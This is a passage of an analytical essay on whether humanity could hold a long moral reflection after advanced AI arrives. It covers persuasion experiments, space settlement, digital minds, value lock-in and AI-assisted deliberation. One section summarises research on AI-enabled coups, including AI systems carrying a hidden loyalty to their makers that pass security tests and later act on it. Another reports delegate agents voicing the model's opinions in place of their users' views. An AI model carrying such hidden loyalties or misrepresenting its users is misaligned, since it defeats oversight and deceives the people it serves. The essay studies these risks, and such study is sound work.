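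In these experiments, AI and human experts tried to persuade online survey participants, so the results don't show how well AI would persuade experts or experienced legislators. Knowledge may help a little, since AI's lead over humans was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less.

The follow-up may matter most for a long reflection. The researchers questioned participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared too. One conversation in the third year of a fifty-year reflection would therefore have little influence on the final vote. A company whose product people consulted every day could keep repeating its case until the vote,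 but Hackenburg and colleagues have not yet tested whether repetition makes the effects last.

### Who owns the advisers?

People may be less guarded with an AI adviser they have chosen themselves than with a political campaign, which they usually know is trying to win their vote. Intent alignment doesn't settle whose intentions the adviser follows when its developer and its user want different things. Anthropic and the US defence department have already fought over whether the developer or the customer decides what a model will refuse to do.

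Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a supplier could tilt contests by deciding which positions its models will argue for. Equal access to the same model would not prevent this, because everyone would get the same slant.

A small slant in the advice voters get can decide a close vote. Suppose each of an assembly's 201 members independently has a 50% chance of voting for a proposal. If they all use an adviser that raises that chance to 54%, the proposal's chance of passing rises from 50% to about 87%. If half of them instead use a rival adviser with an equal slant against the proposal, its chance of passing is about 50%.

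Deliberators might not notice the slant. In the persuasion experiments, people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling that they had learnt a lot. But these were short conversations with strangers, and someone who used an adviser for ten years might learn to spot its habits or come to trust it completely.

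Deliberators can protect themselves by using AI advisers from several companies, provided that the advisers are about equally good. If one company is far ahead, its system may be the only one able to follow the hardest arguments. The deliberators would then have to choose between a better adviser that the company controls and a weaker one that they control themselves.

### Seizing power outright

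Someone who expected to lose the argument might end the reflection. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy. Coup plotters have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate, but AI systems that replaced those people might not refuse.

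Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways a few people could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal to no one else. The leaders of an AI company could build a secret loyalty to themselves into its systems, so that military robots would pass every security test and then carry out a coup once the army had deployed them. Or a few senior people could keep the best systems for weapons design, strategy and hacking to themselves until nobody could resist them.

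Solving intent alignment would make all three easier, because a would-be dictator could count on the machines to follow orders. The argument is still a forecast, since nobody has carried out such a coup, and an army would have to hand much of its work to machines before anyone could. A fifty-year reflection would give the army plenty of time for that handover.

To prevent coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with them, let outsiders audit systems for secret loyalties, and share advanced capabilities among several institutions. They also want governments to buy critical systems from more than one supplier. Training AI to refuse would restrain a president as well as a company, and the defence department's dispute with Anthropic suggests that some governments would resist it.

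The timing of such safeguards matters as much as it does for Alice and Bob. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists power-sharing agreements among the measures feasible only before the explosion, because afterwards the people who would have to give up power may already hold too much of it.

### Why early winners might do less harm

Perhaps several companies and countries will share the gains, with no single winner. Each would then have a reason to expose the others' lobbying and slanted advisers, but they could still have interests in common. The fight over Bores was between two groups of AI investors and employees. According to NDTV Profit, both groups are "unabashed promoters of AI", and both draw largely on tech money. They might check each other on safety rules and still both oppose a fifty-year limit on deployment.

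Wealthy parties may also prefer stability to a gamble. Suppose Alice has 90 of the 100 units and could try to seize the rest at the risk of losing everything. If she values resources in proportion to their square root, she would try only if her chance of failure were below about 5%. This should make a comfortable leader reluctant to attempt a coup. But her preference for stability may also give her a reason to end the reflection early if it seems likely to redistribute her holdings. She could try to do so by quieter means, such as a vote to declare the main questions settled.

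The deliberators could use their own AI to check what others told them. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to extract and check the factual claims in the conversations. A similar tool could warn an assembly about false statements as its members read them. It would be less useful against an adviser that told only the truth but left out whatever hurt its owner's case.

Persuasive AI could even help the weaker side. If it became cheap, a small charity could afford advocacy as good as a large company's, and citizens might be better informed. Both outcomes depend on the deliberators having tools nearly as good as the leader's. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore recommends building and testing AI tools for collective decisions early, so that people are already using them widely when progress speeds up.

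## What could be done meanwhile that the reflection could not undo?

Even if the deliberators were safe, well informed and immune to lobbying, they could still finish too late, because other people could meanwhile do profitable, legal things that made their conclusion impossible to carry out.

Some acts are physically irreversible, such as launching a probe at almost the speed of light, because nobody could catch it. Others can be reversed only with great difficulty. A country that had replaced its civil service with machines, for example, would have to rebuild it. Still others change who has a say or what people value. The people in power afterwards could undo these changes but don't want to. Such changes are the easiest to miss, because everything that follows them looks voluntary.

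### Claiming the solar system

Davidson's Forethought essay covers grabbing resources that nobody owns yet, as well as the argument that a leader could outgrow the world. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. With enough raw materials, a country could in principle surround the sun with solar collectors and multiply its output by a billion without taking anything from anyone.

Davidson doesn't know whether such a grab would be winner-takes-all. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, especially if other countries saw that they would be dominated and therefore resisted. But even a proportional share could make a lead last. A country that took 90% of the sun's energy while it was ahead would keep that share after its rivals caught up in technology.

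Countries far behind on Earth might be tempted too. According to *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, such a country could overtake the leader by being first to build a Dyson swarm, a vast number of collectors orbiting the sun. If collectors can build more collectors and a swarm doubles every year, a country that invests a tenth as much as its rival but starts five years earlier will have 3.2 times as many collectors as the rival starts with. An agreement to leave space alone would therefore have to restrain every country that could launch the first machines.

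A swarm needs robots that can mine and build in space almost unaided, and nobody has them. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that widespread space settlement could become possible surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a forum summary of the essay, he puts the chance of such an explosion starting within ten years at over one in three. This is his personal judgement, and many of the economists discussed earlier would presumably give much lower odds.

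Rivals could reverse a claim in its first years by destroying the collectors or blocking launches, though this might start a war. They wouldn't have long, because a swarm that doubled every year would go from supplying 1% of the energy used on Earth to supplying more than all of it within seven years.

### Would settlers outrun the deliberators?

Claims on other stars might last even longer. MacAskill argues that star systems may be much easier to defend than to conquer, in which case whoever holds them first could keep them indefinitely. If star systems went to whoever reached them first, the most powerful groups at the time would get nearly everything. An auction would favour whoever was richest then, and even a carefully designed allocation could rest on a moral mistake.

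He estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. One minute of that output is more energy than Earth receives from the sun in 1,900 years. Only the owner of a very large swarm could launch a fleet on that scale, so the contest for the solar system might also determine who gets the other stars.

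In 2021 a commenter asked Christiano whether competition would send ships out at top speed before people had finished deliberating. Some ships would go so far that their passengers could never talk to the rest of humanity again. The commenter suggested pausing first, finishing the deliberation first, or sending along digital copies of people who could continue it on board. Ships could also leave early and wait for instructions from Earth, with a cryptographic signature to prove they were genuine.

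Christiano was broadly optimistic about all of these. He expected mature digital minds to think perhaps a million times faster than people, while settlement would take decades to millennia. Owners could also buy a share in every ship and put a trusted delegate on each one. He thought humanity would lose roughly a billionth of the value at stake for each year of delay. He gave no calculation, but the figure fits the billion-year future in MacAskill's case for waiting. At that rate, humanity would lose one part in 20 million of the value by deliberating for fifty years.

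The loss from delay is this small only if everyone waits. Suppose two blocs would each get half of the stars by leaving together, but one waits fifty years while the other takes everything. The bloc that waits loses half of what is at stake, ten million times the loss from a shared delay. Christiano's optimism depends on his expectation that there would be strong global coordination before anyone left, and that people would probably have abandoned "finders keepers" by then.

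The commenter also pointed out that people with biological brains think slowly. Christiano agreed that their deliberation would have to come late. He had imagined giving them ten years or more, perhaps a generation, but conceded that this "might just not be realistic". His tentative best guess was that fast negotiations would first protect slow deliberators from a large competitive loss, and that people would then make up their minds over years or decades.

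Whether a recall could work depends on the speed of the ships. In the earlier example, mining firms launch self-copying machines 40 years before everyone agrees to leave the stars untouched. If the machines travel at half the speed of light, a radio signal sent 40 years after launch would arrive before them at any star more than 40 light-years away. At 90% of light speed, the signal would arrive first only at stars more than 360 light-years away, and at 99% only beyond about 4,000, so the nearest stars would be lost in every case.

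The machines would also have to obey the signal, and, as the commenter noted, a rival on Earth might have no way to check that they would. Christiano's main concern was that anyone who took control of the home government could use the same signal to command the distant colonies. He thought the most likely single reason to settle everything before departure was that attack in space might prove as easy as defence, leading rival colonists to destroy what they were fighting over.

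In *The Case Against The Stars* (2026), a philosopher who introduces himself on the Effective Altruism Forum as Caleb argues that people should refrain from launching self-replicating probes, colonies able to found further colonies, and microbes meant to seed life around other stars until someone has demonstrated robust ways to limit the suffering they might cause. The list would be a useful starting point for a reflection, but it leaves out collectors around the sun. These could stay within reach, yet they may do more to determine who can launch anything later.

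### A slow negotiation over the sea floor

Governments are already negotiating over resources on the deep ocean floor that no country owns. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea declares the international seabed and its minerals the common heritage of mankind. The International Seabed Authority, set up in 1994, can license exploration there, but its members have spent more than a decade trying to agree on rules for commercial mining.

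In June 2021 the Pacific island state of Nauru invoked a clause that gave the International Seabed Authority two years to finish its mining rules. Nauru was sponsoring a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that wants to collect metal-rich nodules from the Pacific floor. The Authority missed that deadline in July 2023, and then its own target of July 2025. Meanwhile, more than 35 countries called for a moratorium or a pause on mining.

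The United States never ratified the convention. On 24 April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under a 1980 American law, including permits for international waters. The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied five days later. In January 2026 the US ocean agency NOAA finalised a rule that lets firms apply for exploration and commercial mining together, and the company filed a new application under it. At the end of January the Authority still had no mining code, and no company had begun commercial mining in international waters.

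The obligations of membership in the Authority did not restrain a state that had never joined. A reflection agreement would have the same gap if one major power stayed outside. The firm also had the advantage of needing permission from only one government, while the negotiators needed agreement among well over a hundred. The Antarctic Treaty, by contrast, suspended territorial claims before anyone could make money from them.

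The comparison understates the problem in other ways. Nodules take millions of years to grow, so mining a patch of seabed is physically irreversible, but it leaves the rest of the ocean floor available. The miner also has to sell the metal and bring its ships into port, which gives other governments some leverage. Most importantly, mined nodules can't be used to collect more nodules, whereas a space industry could use the material it collects to expand. More than four years passed between Nauru's demand and NOAA's rule without any commercial mining, mostly because the industry was slow to get ready. A space industry that doubled every year would have grown 16-fold in four years.

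### Bringing new minds into existence

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) defines a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. Creating one is physically easy to reverse, since its owner can delete the file, but deleting it might be killing someone. If people concluded in year 50 of the reflection that digital minds should never have been made, they would have no decent way to return to a world without them.

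Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts in early 2025. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that digital minds would exist by 2030, 40% by 2040 and 50% by 2050. Assuming the first one was a machine-learning system created by 2040, the median estimate was that digital minds' combined capacity for welfare could match that of a billion humans within five years. Starting from one mind with a human's capacity, the total would have to double every two months to grow that fast.

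Caviola and Saad acknowledge that these forecasts probably overrepresent people who take the subject seriously. Nobody can yet test whether a system has experiences. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) calls digital minds "largely hypothetical" for now, and it counts candidates by observable traits that make a system look like a being with moral claims. Those traits may matter most for the politics. If millions of people believed that their AI companions could suffer, a government would find it very hard to delete the companions, whether or not the belief was true.

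Respondents expected companies to create most of the early digital minds, largely in the United States and China. A company would gain a workforce it could copy, and might also gain votes. Suppose a reflection gives every mind an equal say, and one company creates 10 billion minds that sincerely support its property rights. They would outnumber living humans, and the company would not have to threaten or deceive them, because it chose what they would want. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs whose designers chose their preferences. He adds that designing the next generation could end a traditional source of moral progress, the arrival of young people who disagree with their parents.

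Suspending a digital mind and keeping its file would be less final than deleting it, because the mind could resume when the reflection ended, though it might object strongly to a fifty-year gap. Only not creating the mind leaves both options open, since people can still create it later. The experts leaned slightly in favour of a moratorium until 2040. Supporters thought it would give people time to prepare. Opponents feared that it would delay protective measures and that the first digital minds would then arrive when more was at stake.

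Denying digital minds a vote until the reflection is over would reduce the incentive to mass-produce voters. It would also exclude beings with a strong interest in the outcome, perhaps for decades, so the deliberators would be prejudging one of their most important questions.

### How AI could make an institution last

Governments have always depended on people who die and whose successors disagree with them. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how AGI could remove that dependence. By their definition, a feature of the world is locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes remain plausible afterwards, so lock-in is a matter of degree.

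In MacAskill's summary of their method, one government dominates the world and wants its constitution to last forever. It trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce the constitution. It builds every military and police system to obey the constitution, to prevent anyone from making disloyal systems, and to refer unclear cases to the AGI. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no single disaster can destroy them all. The systems in use will change as they learn, so the government reloads the original from time to time to check that they still have the same goal. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton when Americans disagree about their constitution.

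Two rival countries could enforce a treaty with the kind of mutually inspected systems that Alice and Bob would need. The treaty might prevent a war and protect a long reflection. But its founders would be using their current control over AI to take control away from everyone who came after them.

Whoever commanded the army when such systems became reliable would gain first. Reliable systems would require AGI. When MacAskill wrote in August 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave AGI, on one definition, a 77% chance of arriving by 2045. To undo this afterwards, opponents would have to defeat the enforcers and find every copy. An expiry date would be much easier, but somebody would have to write it in at the start, when the founders would have the least reason to want one.

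Hanson is sceptical of value lock-in. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), his review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that an immortal thing need not have stable values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values change a great deal. Software can be copied forever, but it still deteriorates over time. He also thinks that only a very sudden leap in one AI system's abilities would let a single power impose its values on everyone, and doubts that such a leap will happen.

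Reloading the original AGI partly answers the problem of rot. This government could check whether it has drifted by asking an exact copy of its first enforcer, whereas a firm cannot ask its dead founder. The copy might still be a poor judge of a world 500 years newer than its training, and small errors of interpretation could add up even if its goal never changed. Hanson's doubt about how anyone would come to dominate the world is harder to answer. MacAskill replies that single countries could lock in their own institutions without a world government, and that such a country might later become dominant or keep a stable share of power.

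MacAskill also argues that a ruler needn't achieve permanence at once. A government that is secure for 10 years can use them to secure the next 20, and then the 40 after that. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. Ten such stages would last 10,230 years, and the chance of surviving them depends on how the danger changes:

| Chance of losing power | Chance of lasting 10,230 years |
|---|---|
| 10% in every decade | Effectively zero |
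| 10% in every stage, though each is twice as long as the last | 35% |
| 10% in the first stage, then half as much in each later one | 81% |

A regime as fragile as most in history belongs in the first row. MacAskill argues that AI could move such a regime to the second or third row, because its rulers would make fewer mistakes, live as long as they liked and face fewer surprises from new technology. Nobody has tested this, and a government would look much the same in its first 10 years whichever row it belonged in.

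The same essay answers the broader objection that the effects of anything people do now will fade over thousands of years. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always stops. As a commenter on his forum summary put it more simply, values and institutions change largely because technology, economies and populations do, so values should change more slowly once those slow down. MacAskill guesses that uncertainty about how good the long-run future will be, measured as variance, will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover.

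Values might change even if technology slowed. Christianity spread through the Roman Empire during centuries of slow technical change. Rulers have rarely had much control over what their grandchildren believed, and a society could keep its constitution but come to interpret it differently. MacAskill would say that future rulers will be able to design their descendants. His argument therefore depends more on the power to design minds than on the power to store constitutions.

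The dispute also bears on Hanson's objection that protecting a reflection would itself require irreversible decisions. MacAskill acknowledges this problem, which he calls the "lock-in paradox". But if Hanson is right that values are hard to lock in, the deliberators could recover from some mistakes, since a bad arrangement would eventually decay.

### Promises people make to themselves

Individuals could also close off their own options. MacAskill expects people will eventually be able to edit their beliefs and preferences precisely, digital people first and biological people later. A religious zealot could become unable to doubt, and a party loyalist could make the loyalty permanent. Some edits would also remove the person's reason to reverse them, such as one that makes someone want to obey a teacher and want to keep wanting it.

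In a cruder version that needs no brain surgery, someone could tell an obedient AI to filter out every argument against their present opinions and to ignore any later request to stop. Dai raised this possibility in discussion with Christiano in 2021. He feared that people would absorb bad ideas and then have their AI lock them in, and guessed that failures of deliberation in general could easily reduce the future's potential value by more than half. Christiano guessed a loss of about 10%, mostly because of lock-in, from mistakes that the wisest living people could avoid, and another 10% from harder ones. Neither had data, but Christiano's lower guess was still high enough for him to call this one of his largest concerns about AI after alignment.

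A group whose members bound themselves to a position first would gain bargaining power. If 30% of an assembly can never accept a proposal, a two-thirds majority requires the votes of more than 95% of everyone else. Their opponents would then have a reason to bind themselves too, and the assembly could finish the reflection with no one able to change their mind. Christiano was inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment, although he called this paternalistic. A mandatory delay would be milder. If every such commitment lapsed after five years unless the person renewed it with an unfiltered view of the arguments, most mistakes would be reversible. But enforcing that rule inside people's private AI systems would be very intrusive.

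### Institutions that stop needing people

Someone has to decide to take each of the acts discussed so far, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a change that nobody has to choose. They argue that economies, cultures and states mostly serve people today partly because people vote and shop, but also because these systems can't run without human work. About 60% of American national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI does the work, people lose both the income and the leverage that work gives them.

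The mechanism is clearest in states. A government that depends on taxing wages needs its citizens to be educated and healthy. One funded by oil revenue needs their consent less, and the same might be true of one funded by taxes on AI companies' profits. Elections could continue even as politicians relied on AI to draft laws and explain existing ones.

A firm or ministry gains by replacing people with AI early, because its rivals are still paying for slower human workers. The replacement can start with ordinary software and has no obvious threshold. Suppose a ministry replaces 5% of its remaining staff with AI each year. After ten years it still has 60% of its original staff and the change looks modest, but after fifty it has 8% and almost nobody remembers how to do the work. Kulveit and colleagues expect training to decline even before the jobs disappear, because few people will spend years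 learning a skill that AI is about to acquire.

Going back would at first be expensive but possible. A country could retrain its officials if it accepted worse services for a while. Later, the people who wanted to go back might lack the money, votes that count or the ability to strike. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this, and that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough.

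This is especially difficult for a reflection of Ord's kind, which lets ordinary life continue and restrains only radical steps, because no single layoff in a tax office is a radical step. A law could require human staff in courts, armies and legislatures, but a country that obeyed it would fall behind one that did not.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition, and that all their feedback loops make matters worse. He argues that people react to what they think AI will do to them, much as depositors can ruin a sound bank by believing it is about to fail. The expectation of very powerful AI could therefore cause strikes, mass movements or a sudden political break, which he calls a social singularity, before the technology arrives.

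Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but argue that companies enriched by automation would use their money to influence governments and public opinion, so that defeats in one area would weaken people in the others. The 2026 elections partly support Jedlička's objection, since the AI industry's spending provoked a backlash, though at a time when voters still had all their usual power. His objection is strongest in these early years and weakens as states come to depend less on the people who are protesting. Resistance also might not protect the reflection, because a revolt violent enough to stop the handover could easily stop the reflection too.

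## Could AI finish the reflection before the race overtakes it?

Most of the dangers described so far grow with time, so the simplest protection would be to finish quickly. AI that thinks 1,000 times faster than people could work through a century of argument in about five weeks. If a reflection needed nothing more, two blocs might hold back from racing for a summer, and neither would gain much by cheating.

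AI can speed up the reflection only so much, because people must do part of the work themselves, at their own pace. Suppose a reflection would take 100 years without AI, with 90 years spent on work that AI can speed up 1,000-fold and 10 on work that only people can do. AI would finish its part in 33 days, but the whole reflection would still take about 10.1 years. An economy that doubled every year would grow more than 1,000-fold in that time.

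If people must do a share h of the work and AI speeds up the rest s-fold, the reflection takes 100h + 100(1 − h)/s years. Once s is large, faster machines barely help. With a human share of 10%, a million-fold speed-up would save only about one more month. The human share matters far more, as these figures for a 1,000-fold speed-up show:

| Human share of the work | Length of the reflection | Growth of an economy that doubles yearly | Growth at 30% a year |
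|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 weeks | 1.07-fold | 1.03-fold |
| 1% | 1.1 years | 2.1-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 5% | 5.1 years | 34-fold | 3.8-fold |
| 10% | 10.1 years | 1,090-fold | 14-fold |
| 25% | 25.1 years | 35 million-fold | 720-fold |

Sytsma tested what a follower could do once its rival was five times as rich. An economy that doubles yearly reaches five times its starting size in 2.3 years. For the reflection to finish by then, people could do only about 2% of the work.

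Yearly doubling is an extreme assumption. At 3.5% a year, the rate forecasters expected even after rapid AI progress, an economy grows by only about 40% in ten years, and a ten-year reflection would cost little. The slow human steps that delay deliberation might also delay factories and ministries, as Jones's account of weak links suggests.

AI might speed up philosophy before it speeds up industry, because philosophy needs no laboratories or mines. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for Forethought, the blogger Matthew Adelstein (Bentham's Bulldog) expects philosophy to progress faster than experimental fields for this reason. AI could then finish its share of the reflection before factories began to multiply rapidly, but people would still have to do their share during that growth.

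### What would people still have to do?

People would have to understand the results. Suppose AI condensed its ninety years of philosophy into 1,000 books of 100,000 words each. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need more than two years to read them all. AI could condense them further into a single book, but readers would then be trusting it to decide which arguments to leave out.

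People would also have to consent, and someone can understand an argument and still reject it. AI could draft a settlement overnight, but governments would have to negotiate it and citizens would need a chance to object. Negotiating treaties and new institutions can take years, and in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that superintelligence would always shorten this dramatically.

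Some changes of mind may take longer than a lifetime. Christiano says the kinds of moral change people know and trust come from talking, gradually refining norms and raising new generations. Nobody knows whether a reflection would need new generations to grow up, but if it needed two, at 25 years each, it would take 50 years however fast AI could think. Adults do change their minds, but a reflection confined to people already alive would lose the young dissenters whom MacAskill counts as a source of moral progress.

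People might reject even a correct conclusion if they thought a machine had reached it for them. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it. Reluctance was greatest among those already sceptical of AI. The participants were judging the idea without having seen what an AI could produce, so experience might change some of their minds.

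To reduce the work left to living people, digital copies of people could deliberate at machine speed, or AI could predict what people would conclude without their having to deliberate. Living people would still have to decide whether the copies or predictions represented their views. Christiano can imagine humanity eventually relying on such predictions, but only once everyone is ready, which he thinks would be many years after doing so first became possible.

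### How much time might people get?

Christiano had imagined people having ten years or more, but he doubted they would get even that long. Dai thought it fairly likely that humanity would need at least a hundred years to solve its philosophical problems.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that, by default, there will be no time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error, though superintelligent advisers might help significantly. They cite Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis negotiations and later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been far riskier. If the crisis had unfolded ten times faster, it would have lasted 31 hours.

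They would leave some problems to later AI. Nanotechnology and tools for reshaping human preferences will probably arrive late, when much better advice is available, so most people gain little by preparing for them now. They would not put off work on the concentration of power, highly destructive weapons or damage to public reasoning, because these problems could arrive before any AI able to manage them.

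Interstellar settlement falls in between. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a temporary agreement not to send probes to settle space beyond the solar system, which would give people time to work out, with superintelligent help, how to govern settlement. Governments would have to agree on the ban early, but could leave the harder question of governance until later. A ban would be a much smaller job than stopping the whole race, though countries would still be free to surround the sun with collectors in the meantime.

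Good advice also helps only if leaders take it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that politicians already choose advisers partly for loyalty and shared ideology, and might follow a superintelligence only when they liked what it told them. Building enough trust for them to follow advice they dislike could take years.

### Experiments with AI mediators and delegates

Researchers have tried using AI to speed up group deliberation. The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, which a Google DeepMind team described in 2024. The team tested it in 2023 with 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*. Participants wrote their opinions on a question. One language model drafted statements for the group, and a second predicted how strongly people would endorse each one. Participants then criticised the chosen draft, and the system revised it.

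*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a later paper by members of the same team, adds that groups were less divided afterwards. The AI's first drafts weighted majority and minority views by how many people held them, while the revised drafts tended to give minority views more weight.

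This is good evidence that AI can help strangers find common ground on a policy question, but weaker evidence about moral truth, because the system searches for whatever people will endorse now. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason with one another. Ord wanted a consensus that people would still accept in a thousand years, and the system can't test whether one reached in an afternoon would last that long.

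The Habermas Machine replaces the mediator, but participants still have to read, write and come back for another round. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website designed to hand that work to AI agents. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. It then joins deliberations while the user is away, writes an opinion on the user's behalf and ranks the proposed group statements, and it can propose one itself. By May 2026 the site had 159 agents and 140 deliberations.

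Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone were more alike than opinions written after an interview on the topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 against 0.649, on a scale where identical texts score 1. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the agents were partly giving the language model's opinion instead of their users'. More notes didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive.

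Users could correct anything their agents wrote, and a weekly email prompted them to check. Of the 91 people whose site-hosted agents had submitted opinions, only 8 had revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but users may not know about most of the deliberations their agents have joined. Low and colleagues leave open whether delegated deliberation changes the minds of the people it represents. Their system takes very little human time, probably because it leaves out much of the understanding and consent that a reflection needs.

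Their results also suggest that a reflection's conclusions could be too vague to carry out. The researchers had two AI judges score ten ways of producing a group statement. The site's own method scored highest for representing the agents, but only 1.5 and 2.2 out of 5 for being specific enough to act on. A single model told to be specific scored 2.9 and 3.9, though the judges disagreed sharply about whether its statements still represented the agents. A fast reflection could easily end in a statement about respecting future generations that every bloc signs but interprets differently.

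### Could anyone trust a fast answer?

Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, argues that a good long-run future requires right answers to many philosophical questions that humans find very hard. He lists five ways this could happen:

1. People solve the important problems first and build the answers into AI.
2. They solve metaphilosophy, meaning that they come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and build that into AI.
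3. AI learns philosophical reasoning from people, or uses simulations of them.
4. Everyone stops technological progress after AI arrives but before space settlement, and reflects for thousands or millions of years.
5. AI protects users who care about philosophy, and secures them a fair share of the universe, until they have found the answers.

Dai thinks that competition, poor coordination and human weaknesses make it hard to follow any of these routes without something going wrong.

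Speeding up the reflection could make matters worse. In the discussion under the post, Dai points out that scientists can check ideas against experiments, so engineers can push AI to advance quickly in science and notice when it goes wrong. Philosophy has no equivalent check. Developers must either keep AI philosophy slow, and let technology get further ahead of it, or speed it up and risk going wrong without noticing. The market may also pay them more for technical skill than for wisdom.

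Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that an obedient AI could help its overseers with metaphilosophy too, if they cared about it. He said AI would have plenty of philosophical writing to learn from, and suggested that humans are only just capable of philosophy, which might leave AI more room to improve on them there than in engineering. Shah called these intuitions fragile and admitted he had no good arguments for his optimism. Dai accepted that AI might acquire philosophical ability as mysteriously as humans did, but asked how anyone would know whether it was helping.

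Another commenter, William_S, suggested that a pretty good future might require far less philosophy than the best possible one. Dai agreed there was a significant chance of this but did not want to rely on it. If William_S is right, people could stop reflecting once they had ruled out the worst mistakes, which might take years instead of centuries. They would still need a way to tell that they had reached that point.

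Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions, and that even if it failed, AI would probably get closer than humans. In one of his plans, philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, whether or not the philosophers agree with the conclusions. The best systems then grade the next generation, and so on. This depends on good philosophy being easier to recognise than to produce.

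Errors could build up over the generations. If each of ten generations had a 95% chance of grading soundly, the chance that all ten did would be only about 60%. Moorhouse doubts that this sort of self-evaluation works well enough, according to Forethought's outline of a podcast conversation.

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, proposes a second plan. Developers would train several superintelligences to reason in different ways, test them on questions with checkable answers, and then ask the best performer the uncheckable ones. This would at least expose bad reasoning about evidence. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the test might miss what matters in ethics, where a perfect reasoner with the wrong starting intuitions could still reach the wrong view.

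He would most trust conclusions that different methods agree on. But systems trained on much the same human writing may agree because they share its mistakes. On Low and colleagues' site, agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, wrote opinions that were as similar to one another as those of the site's own agents.

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, tested something close to the ladder's first rung, whether AI judges arguments as an expert would. They collected 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Human experts rated each critique for qualities such as clarity, correctness and how badly it damaged its target, and AI models then rated the same critiques. The main measure was how often a model ranked two critiques of the same text in the wrong order, with larger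 mistakes counting for more.

Random ratings scored 0.173 on this measure, where lower is better. GPT-4o (2024) scored 0.146 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 0.080. This is progress, but the standard was the judgement of one researcher, Emery Cooper, who rated nearly all the critiques. The models might also have used style as a cue, since AI-written critiques were more often weak.

One text in the collection is an attempt to derive a moral duty from plain facts. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique of it is that the first premise already contains an "ought". The three experts gave this critique almost no credit, because the first premise only states a fact about what Aunt Dahlia believes. The "ought" comes in with the second premise, which makes her an authority on what people should do. Claude Opus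 4 gave the critique 0.9 out of 1 and called it insightful.

Letting models reason at length before answering didn't reliably help. In ten comparisons of similar models with and without it, scores improved in six, worsened in three and stayed the same in one. Most of the changes were small. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on maths and code, where they can check the answers, and that it doesn't carry over. That fits Dai's worry and is a bad sign for machine-speed philosophy, which depends on more thinking producing better answers. The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

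In a later post, *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, Dai adds that good alignment work seems to require a correct understanding of what values are. Philosophers have not settled that, so he thinks the right attitude for now is confusion or uncertainty. He has become less hopeful that an AI will be both aligned and very good at philosophy.

People also need time to check AI's philosophy. Cooper and colleagues needed 5 to 15 minutes to rate even a short critique. Suppose each bloc's AI finished its work in five weeks and the two disagreed about who may own the stars. No experiment could show which was right, and each government would be tempted to believe the answer that suited it. People would have to check the reasoning themselves, so the human share of the work would grow at the time when delay was most dangerous for the blocs.

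## Could people deliberate while AI competes on their behalf?

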